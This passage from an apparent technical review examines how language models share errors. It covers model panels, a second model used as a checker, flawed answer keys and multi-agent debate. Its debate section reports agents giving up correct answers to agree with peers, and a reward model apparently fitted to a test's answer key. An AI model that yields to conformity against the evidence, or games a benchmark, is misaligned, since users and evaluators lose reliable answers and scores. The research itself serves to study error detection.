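The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the panel was very large, with 67 models that included some of the best available in mid-2026, and shared errors still remained on the math problems. This suggests that adding models is not enough to remove them.

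Chen also tried to predict the 5.2% from the correlations between pairs of models. A standard statistical model, which assumes that joint failures come from many small, smoothly varying influences, gave 2.3%. There was no gap for two models, but it grew with the size of the group. Chen attributes this to questions on which every model fails together. For example, if that happens on 5% of questions, and each model is independently wrong on 20% of the rest, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of all questions and five are all wrong on just over 5%. Adding another 62 models lowers the rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

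The two rows on science are the most useful comparison, because the 79 free-response questions also appeared in multiple-choice form. Taking away the options raised the all-wrong rate from about zero to 12.7%. Guessing probably explains much of this. With four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and if 52 such models guessed independently, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can really answer. (A panel of five language models graded the free-response answers, and although they mostly agreed with each other, Kohli's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on that.)

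Whether models disagree when they are all wrong depends heavily on the kind of question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, all 37 models got the same 160 ten-option questions wrong, but they all chose the same wrong option on only one. Flagging every question with at least one dissenting answer would have caught the other 159. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 (5.7%), and they agreed every time because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Developers who want disagreement to reveal errors should therefore let models give a specific answer instead of asking them to approve or reject one.

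### A poor vote can still be a good alarm

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The weaker models alone can't explain the majority vote's poor accuracy. The models were about 75% accurate on average, and if 15 models that accurate made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that more reliable answers must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

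That is a fair conclusion about correcting errors, but flagging every question on which the models disagreed would have caught most of the vote's errors. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, all were wrong on 5, and some were right and some wrong on the other 205. The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and the models disagreed on at least 43 of those. Gemini was wrong on 29, and at least one other model gave the right answer on at least 24 of those.

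Checking for disagreement would also have flagged at least two thirds of the questions, and only about one in nine flags would have exposed an error by Gemini. A lawyer could hardly use such a check for every question. A higher disagreement threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss errors where only one or two models answered correctly.

Replacing the vote with a program that picks which model to trust is difficult too. Chen tried four such programs on a group of 15 models. The best one achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over the best single model, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. The questions contained little information about which model would be right when they disagreed.

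The five questions that every model in the Colombian test got wrong are also not clear evidence of shared mistakes. Manrique and colleagues attribute one failure to a document the models never received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a disputed legal doctrine. Only the other two, where the correct options were "both" and "none", look like the result of a shared tendency, because the models tended to choose a concrete answer instead.

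### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that even models built in isolation will fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. When models share an error because of a common bad habit, a developer can expose it by replacing one of them with a model that lacks the habit, but if the question is simply too hard, switching to another equally good model will probably not expose the error.

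In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors and concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with noise.

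But this measure can be high even for forecasters whose answers are unrelated. Suppose two people each toss their own coin on every question to choose between answering 30% and 70%. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.86, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

Spiro's other results are better evidence. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus community's was 0.084, so the questions were not simply unpredictable. (The models saw only each question and its background, while the human forecasters could look for more information.)

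Researchers have tried to settle the matter by adjusting for difficulty, with nearly opposite results. Kohli used the 100 human labels to measure difficulty, treating a sentence pair as harder if people disagreed about it more. Kohli then sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty and simulated nine judges that made errors independently, at the real judges' rates for each level. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel's. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels.

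Zinner's working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) used past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median similarity between models was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. Zinner then estimated each question's difficulty from how the models had done on it, and calculated how far their errors still correlated after accounting for difficulty. The median fell to −0.018, practically zero.

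The difference may come from which models were used to estimate difficulty. Suppose ten models learned from an encyclopedia with mistakes in it, so all ten get the same 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If an analyst estimates difficulty from these ten models' answers, the 50 questions will look extremely hard. Ten failures on an extremely hard question are no surprise, so adjusting for difficulty removes the correlation between the models' errors. If the analyst adds ten models that learned from a better encyclopedia, the 50 questions will look less hard, and the first ten models' errors will still be correlated after the adjustment.

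Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found this effect in real data. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) When they adjusted the Helm results for difficulty using all 72 models in their version of the data, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They then repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be alike, and found almost no correlation between them. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models. They saw the same pattern with 40 closely related programs for predicting people's incomes, which looked independent until the researchers added other types of program.

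They also prove that a sufficiently detailed description of the questions can make any group of models look independent. For example, if the analyst sorted the questions by which models fail on them, each model would be always right or always wrong within a category, leaving no variation to correlate. So the analyst has to decide in advance which differences between questions count as difficulty and which count as part of the shared error.

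This makes Zinner's result hard to interpret, because we would expect a median near zero whether or not the models share errors. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to include. Zinner has published only summaries, not individual results, so other researchers can't rerun the whole analysis. In a new test with ten models and 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained after the adjustment. Zinner is right, though, that high raw similarity doesn't prove models share a hidden defect.

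Kohli's measure comes from people, so it can't absorb the models' shared errors in this way. However, people and models may find different sentences hard, in which case it removes too little. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Together with their excess of "contradiction" answers, this is the best evidence here that the models share habits and don't just struggle with the same hard questions. Jo and colleagues found further evidence in the Hugging Face data, where the models' groupings matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at. For the Helm models, they concluded that the data couldn't settle the question.

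Some of the shared error is therefore probably avoidable, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. A developer may find it more useful to look at the questions where models share an error and check whether any other available model, or a person, gets them right.

### When every model receives the same bad input

Models can also fail together because they receive the same faulty information, for example when they all read the same search result. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested this with eight deployed models and 1,677 tasks, such as arithmetic and extracting information from text. Each task contained a deliberate error that the models had to find and repair. In one condition, all eight models received the same version of the error, and in the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool.

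| | Separate random draws | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per model | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 77 (4.59%) | 117 (6.98%) |

The models' average accuracy barely changed, but the number of tasks that no model repaired rose by half. A developer who tracked only the average would not have noticed this increase.

The result is preliminary. Zinner reports that the study didn't meet its own criteria for confirmation, because the analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan and skipped a check that it would have failed. A repair also counted only if the model followed a strict output format, so a model could notice the error and still fail. When Zinner looked only at whether the models noticed the error, he found no clear sign that sharing it made them miss it together more often. The experiment is better evidence about joint failures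 to correct an error than about joint failures to flag one.

Zinner's earlier paper suggests that how often models fail together depends heavily on the kind of fault. Severely conflicting instructions made joint failure about 4.3 times as common. Wrong evidence that the models could still recover from had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one. Zinner had also predicted that varying the models' sources of evidence would reduce shared errors more than replacing one model with another, but two tests contradicted this. Giving each model different documents may still prevent some joint failures, but developers can't assume from this evidence that it will work better than changing the model.

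## Using a second language model to flag errors

Language models share many errors but not all, so a second model can still expose a useful number of the first model's mistakes. The obvious way is to compare both models' answers to each question. Gorbett and Jana tested a method that takes less compute, in which the second model reads the first model's answer but doesn't write its own.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

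A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A developer can therefore feed the first model's answer to a second model and look up the probability that the second model gives each token. The score is

surprise = e^(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens).

If the second model gives a one-token answer a probability of 80%, the surprise is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the probability is 2%, the surprise is 50. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 50% and 2%, the surprise is 10, the geometric mean of 2 and 50. Averaging keeps an answer from scoring high just because it is long. The method needs no labels or training, and the second model runs only once per answer.

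Gorbett and Jana also calculated the second model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the first model chose. If the second model gives "1941" a probability of 98% and the first model wrote "1942", the surprise is high but the entropy is low.

They paired seven small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia and grade-school math. The numbers below are the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They are averages over pairs in which the second model was more accurate by more than 5 percentage points.

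| Signal | MMLU | Trivia, with a text to consult | Trivia, from memory | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

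The surprise score did best on MMLU, where it averaged 0.727 over all 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. It was the better signal for 12 of those pairs. On trivia, it was no better than entropy.

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than the surprise score on every test, and much better on math. The main advantage of the surprise score is that reading a long solution takes a model much less computing than writing one. This saves little on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. A developer with enough computing power to generate a second answer should therefore usually do so.

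The surprise score can also fail badly. When a Qwen model checked a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions that came with a text to consult, the surprise score got 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy got 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had similar gaps in their knowledge. A correct answer can also look surprising if its wording is unexpected.

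The researchers then used the score for routing, which means sending some questions to the more accurate second model and keeping the first model's answer for the rest. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 70%. If sending the 30% of questions with the highest surprise raises accuracy to 68%, routing has closed 80% of the gap. Gorbett and Jana averaged this figure over every possible share of questions sent. On MMLU, surprise averaged 0.803 and the first model's entropy 0.546. On math, the figures were 0.628 and 0.583. (They describe zero as the result of random routing, but by their formula it is 0.5, since sending a random 30% of questions closes 30% of the gap. The first model's entropy was therefore barely better than chance on MMLU.)

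### Errors that a model makes every time

Taking ten samples from the first model worked better than the surprise score on three of the four tests. A second model may still be necessary, though, because those averages mix errors that vary from sample to sample with errors that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* separates the two, counting an error as consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, repeated sampling scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because consistent errors don't vary across samples, while some right answers vary a little.

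When a model answers a hard question many times, its answers can often agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions, with 50 samples for each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed on an answer. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong.

A second model often does not repeat the first model's error. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a Qwen model consistently got wrong. Kim and colleagues found a 60% match between wrong answers on one leaderboard. The 9.6% is much lower partly because its denominator includes questions that Llama got right.

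The most direct comparison of one model with several comes from Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They used five models of similar size from different makers on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization. For each question, they calculated

extra disagreement = similarity among the model's own answers − similarity between its answers and the other models' answers.

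Suppose a model names the same wrong city every time, so the average similarity among its answers is 1. If their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3, the extra disagreement is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the model's answers instead vary, with an average similarity of 0.4 to each other, the extra disagreement is only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, because repeated sampling has already shown most of the model's uncertainty.

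Extra disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones best where the model was most consistent, which is where repeated sampling is least useful. It was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer. Hamidieh and colleagues also added extra disagreement to the model's own inconsistency, which is 1 minus the similarity among its own answers. The sum simplifies to 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers and those of other models. This sum flagged errors better than the model's own inconsistency did when both methods used ten answers per question. A developer sampling ten answers would therefore do better to take two from each of five models than ten from one.

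### How many answers to review

A score like surprise can take any value, so the developer has to choose a threshold above which a person reviews the answer. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and the threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 300 wrong answers and 950 right ones. The other 8,750 answers pass without review, and 200 of them are wrong.

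Reviewers would therefore find an error in about one in four flagged answers, compared with one in twenty answers picked at random. The error rate among answers that reach users unreviewed would fall from 5% to 2.3%. Flagging 60% of wrong answers and leaving 90% of right answers alone is realistic. For a signal with only two values, "same" and "different", the score in the first table is the average of those two rates, here 0.75, which is about what comparing answers achieved on MMLU.

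The next table adds a higher and a lower threshold, with invented rates.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Reviews | Reviews per error found | Errors among unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 (30%) | 190 (2%) | 340 | 2.3 | 350 of 9,660 (3.6%) |
| Middle | 300 (60%) | 950 (10%) | 1,250 | 4.2 | 200 of 8,750 (2.3%) |
| Low | 425 (85%) | 3,325 (35%) | 3,750 | 8.8 | 75 of 6,250 (1.2%) |

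The last errors take more reviews to find than the average number of reviews per error suggests. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 150 more errors but requires 910 more reviews, or about 6 per error. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 125 errors but requires 2,500 more reviews, or 20 per error. The low threshold is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed error outweighs the work of 20 reviews.

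The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 50 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the middle threshold would produce 30 true flags and 995 false ones, so reviewers would find an error in about one flag out of 34. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones, as the arbiters in the breast-screening study often did.

A developer can set the number of reviews without any labels, for example by reviewing the 10% of answers with the highest scores. But to find out what share of the errors this catches, the developer needs labels for some of the answers that were not flagged. If reviewers look only at flagged answers, they will miss the errors that both models make.

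### Does a checker from another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues measured those shared errors directly. They tested 15 models from five families, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true or false. The claims ranged from simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, to statements about a passage or a film review.

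The researchers read each model's verdict from both its output and its activations. The output was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an output. To turn these into a verdict, the researchers used two kinds of probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled claims to tell true claims from false ones. One kind uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

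With the average-based probe, the two models both wrongly accepted the same 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for their outputs. The models answered "Yes" too readily, so the researchers first adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. Reading the activations helped almost entirely by making each model's verdicts more accurate, not by making their errors more independent. The false agreement that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

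Even with the probes, disagreement exposed only 43% (average-based probe) or 39% (logistic regression) of the better reader's errors. The next table gives the figures behind the finding that a second model from another family hardly reduces false agreement.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, average-based probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, average-based probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
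| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families with both probes, but false agreement was slightly lower across families with the average-based probe and slightly higher with the logistic one. This is partly because two families had only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, while with the average-based probe it was still lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%).

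Using a model from a different family therefore reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from the same family. Picking the pair with the least correlated errors can even lead to more false agreement. On questions about a passage, that pair had 12.8% false agreement, twice the 6.3% of the best pair, because its models were less accurate. A developer would do better to measure false agreement for each candidate pair on a labeled sample.

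Gorbett and Jana were more optimistic about using a checker from a different family. On MMLU, they found that a checker didn't need to be much more accurate than the first model, and they concluded that the difference in training was the important factor. But they had no pairs of equally sized models from the same family. Their tables do contain seven cases in which a small model had two larger checkers, one from its own family and one from another. The surprise score was higher with the checker from the same family in all seven, although in one case by only 0.001. When the checkers wrote their own answers instead, the more accurate checker did better in all four cases on MMLU and math, whichever family it came from. The small models came from only two families, but these cases also suggest that a checker's accuracy matters more than which family it comes from.

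### Finding some shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues measured part of it without them by giving both models a claim and its opposite. One pair is "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both statements, they have agreed on a false one, and we can tell this without knowing which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor because false agreement can't be lower.

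Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10, so their actual false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false statement. If both do, they accept "larger" and reject "smaller", and their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip.

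They prove that no higher minimum can be derived from the models' verdicts, much as Afrin and Shihab did for judges' scores. If both models accept the same statement in a pair and reject the other, their verdicts are the same whichever statement is true.

The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how the models fail. With the unadjusted outputs, it was between 71% and 98% on the four datasets that supplied opposites, partly because the models tended to say "Yes" to everything. After the adjustment, the range was 30% to 78%, and with the probes it was 5% to 77%. The floor accounts for less when a model answers opposites more consistently, because more of the model's remaining errors are flips.

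The floor also depends on well-made pairs. If someone paired "The Nile flows through Egypt" with "The Nile flows through Sudan", two models that accepted both would be right, but the method would count an error. The floor is therefore best suited to an audit before release, when a developer has time to check the pairs. A low floor doesn't show that the models are safe to rely on.

### Ranking the answers on which models agree

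The consistency floor also doesn't show which of the remaining agreed claims are wrong. To help find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a false-agreement detector, which uses both models' activations to rank only the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. With the average-based probe, the detector scored 0.82 when the training and test claims came from the same dataset. It scored about 0.65 on a dataset not used in training.

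On simple facts, the top tenth of the detector's ranking contained 78% of the shared errors when the detector had trained on similar facts, but only 38% when it had trained on the other four datasets. In 67 of 428 tests on unfamiliar data, it ranked the claims the models agreed on worse than chance would.

The second model added nothing to the detector. A version that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than the version that used both. A probe trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones, without any examples of false agreement, did better still, at 0.90. So a better probe of one model's activations was enough to detect the shared errors.

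Without labels for the new data, a developer can rank agreed claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. This scored 0.71 with the average-based probe and 0.77 with the logistic one. When reviewers checked the top tenth, about 23% of those claims were shared errors, compared with 10% for claims picked at random. A team could therefore review disagreements first and spend any remaining time on the least certain agreements. (The probes still need labeled claims for their own training.)

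These experiments used fixed claims, and the researchers turned off reasoning mode in the models that had it. Models that check each other's answers, or that reason before judging, may share more or fewer errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores treat an answer key as correct. But people write answer keys and make mistakes, so when a model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, for example, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D on a question for which the key listed B. Either the four models shared an error or the key was wrong, and their answers alone don't show which.

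In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used conflicts between models' answers and the answer key to clean up 15 popular tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model contradicted the key. One question described 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2.

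In the 14 text-only tests, the researchers removed 310 of 3,062 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to 26 more. On most of the tests, flawed questions and wrong answer keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The inspection also found simple questions that leading models really did get wrong. Developers had often dismissed the last few percent of errors on such tests as noise in the answer key, which was only partly right.

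Vendrow and colleagues point out that they would have missed a bad question if every model agreed with the answer key, for instance because all the models read an ambiguous question as its author intended.

Checking every disagreement on a large test takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which models' disagreements to trust. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared several ways of ranking suspicious answers, using 114 models and almost 21,000 questions. Among the 200 questions on which the most models contradicted the answer key, the key was wrong in 73.5%. When they counted only the ten strongest models, this rose to 91.5%.

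Their own method reached 95%. For each question, it fits two curves that relate a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. One curve rises to 100% for the most capable models, and the other falls to zero. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more suspicious the key. A hard question with a correct key also produces many conflicts, but these come mostly from weaker models.

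The study used GPT-5.4 to determine which keys were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models. If those models shared an error, the study could have counted a correct key as wrong. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand and found that many bad labels came from mechanical rules or uncorrected errors in older tests.

Land and Bikel also found that a model's agreement with the answer key can be suspicious when the key appears to be wrong. One reward model matched the key on 78% of such questions, while other reward models did so on 38%. A model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key unless it has learned from that test or similar data. Land and Bikel consider both accidental exposure and excessive tuning to the test possible.

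Models can now expose mistakes by leading experts in the same way. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Because disagreements prompted the recheck, the answer key could still contain errors that Astra and an expert both made.

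A weaker checker may add little once the main model is this accurate. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, all of which Astra also solved. Using Opus to check Astra would therefore have raised three false alarms. Opus also failed the one problem that Astra got wrong, so comparing them could have exposed the error only if their wrong answers differed.

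## Debate, assigned critics and the loss of independence

In most of the comparisons so far, the language models answered separately. Developers can also let models read and criticize one another's answers, or tell one model to object to whatever another writes. Both methods are meant to find objections that a simple comparison would miss. But a model that has read another's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

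### How a debate works

The usual debate procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question separately. The developer then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and asks it to update its own answer. The developer can repeat this step for more rounds and settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote.

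In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 gems and the other answered 595, the correct total. After reading the second agent's answer, the first corrected its count of the rubies but not of the emeralds, and changed its total to 560. In the next round, it also answered 595.

Three agents debating for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On grade-school math, debate got 85.0% right and the vote got 81.0%. Debate sometimes reached the right answer even when every agent started with a wrong one, which a vote can't do. Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents tended to agree with each other readily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

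Agreeable agents make errors harder to detect. In the gem example, the two opening answers differed, so a developer would have known that one was wrong. The final answers matched, and they would also have matched if the second agent had given in to the first.

### Debate against voting at equal cost

Debate also had more computing power than the vote in that comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

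KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the agents' own answers and the second counts the cost of reading each other's. If r is one half, three agents debating for two rounds cost as much as nine independent answers. The vote had only three.

Debate loses most of its advantage when compared with methods that use the same amount of compute. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tasks, but it was no better than a vote among nine independent answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

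In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) took a vote on the opening answers from the debate, so the vote always needed less computation than the debate. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests with five agents.

| Model | One agent | Vote on opening answers | After 2 rounds of debate | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

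Arithmetic strongly affected Qwen's averages, since voting got 99% of those problems right and two rounds of debate got 76%. On professional medicine questions, debate did slightly better than voting. Assigning the agents roles such as "doctor" and "psychologist" didn't change this pattern much. With roles, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medicine and voting scored 82.4%, but on grade-school math debate scored only 80.3% and voting scored 93.7%.

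Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reexamined nine published studies. Multi-agent systems, including debate, were on average 4.2 points less accurate than repeated sampling or a single model with a matched budget. They were less accurate on average in eight of the nine studies, but six of the nine were skeptical audits, so the results may not represent the wider literature. In a further test, he replaced the other agents' messages with answers to unrelated questions. Accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.7% in the real debate, so the messages' content seems to have contributed little.

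### How separate errors become shared ones

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by comparing each agent to an urn of colored balls. Suppose 60% of the balls stand for the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, then adds a matching ball for each answer it sees. If every agent starts with the same urn, on average 60% of the added balls will also stand for the right answer, so the average chance of a right answer stays at 60%. Any single debate may still drift toward the right answer or away from it.

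But the agents' errors do not stay independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 68% of questions and all five are wrong on only 1%. If they talk and then all adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority vote is now right on only 60% of questions, and all five are wrong together on 40%, up from 1%.

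Real debates do this to a lesser extent. On 250 difficult exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five copies of a small Llama model ended a debate unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate's final vote was about as accurate as a vote on its opening answers. Flagging any dissent would therefore have caught about 62% of the wrong answers after the debate, but roughly 95% with independent answers. (Independent answers probably also differ more often when the majority is right, so the higher coverage would mean more reviews.)

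Larger models may not be better at resisting pressure to conform. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a measure of conformity to peers rose from 73.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 95.4% for one with 32 billion. Agreement among the larger agents reached 96.5% by the third round, but their debate produced the right answer only 58.6% of the time. When each agent instead revised its own answer without seeing the others', accuracy was 63.0%, using about a third of the resources.

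### When a right answer gives way

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared teams of identical models with teams of different models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each team's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate.

| Team | Commonsense | Exam questions (MMLU) | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
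| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Differences of a point or two could be chance, but debate lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions for all ten teams in the study. Replacing one of three Llamas with Mistral, the weakest model, roughly doubled the drop. But the team with one of each model improved on two of the three tests, so mixing models is not always harmful.

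Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This is the worst case for error detection, because the lone dissenter is the only sign that the others are wrong. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes.

In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model judged answers and criticized one another's verdicts. When their first verdicts differed, the correct agent abandoned its verdict in 35–40% of cases. Accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, partly because the debate stopped early if the agents agreed. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time after starting in a wrong majority, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and a lighter version of Gemini only 3.6%.

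Whether a round of debate raises accuracy depends on both kinds of change. If agents correct a share g of their wrong answers and lose a share l of their right ones, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy falls whenever it starts above

g / (g + l).

With g at 30% and l at 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66%, but agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, because they have few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that g and l don't depend on how many other agents are right, and Wynn and colleagues' results contradict this assumption.

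To estimate how much these losses lowered accuracy, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to prevent them. When every agent kept a right answer once it had given one, accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote's 76.9%. So debate did produce useful corrections, but the agents could not reliably tell them from mistakes.

### How similar models reinforce a misconception

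Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain why a shared misconception is hard to correct through debate. In their account, an agent treats every answer it reads as evidence about the idea behind the question, and multiplies the evidence together. Suppose an agent at first gives the right idea four times the probability of a common misconception. It then reads three wrong answers, and gives each one twice the probability under the misconception as under the right idea. Together, the three answers multiply the odds in favor of the misconception by eight, so the agent now gives the misconception twice the probability of the right idea.

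If three agents in a debate reach the same answer independently, it is reasonable for a fourth to adopt it. But if all three learned the same mistake from similar training data, the second and third answers add no new evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that, in their framework, the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They also prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the idea that the agents find most likely eventually stops changing from round to round. They don't expect extra models to help much, because different models' training data overlap.

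They tested this pull by showing models 11 prepared responses. The more responses gave the same answer, the more likely a model was to repeat it. Showing only the five responses that differed most from one another weakened the effect. This intervention and two others, which removed less relevant responses and corrected mistakes in the rest, raised a GPT-3.5 team's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 63% to 69%.

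Using two kinds of model wasn't enough by itself. In all 12 comparisons that Estornell and Liu's results allow, the mixed team was less accurate after an ordinary debate than the better of the two teams that each used only one of its models. This is partly because half of each mixed team consisted of the weaker model.

### Models with orders to object

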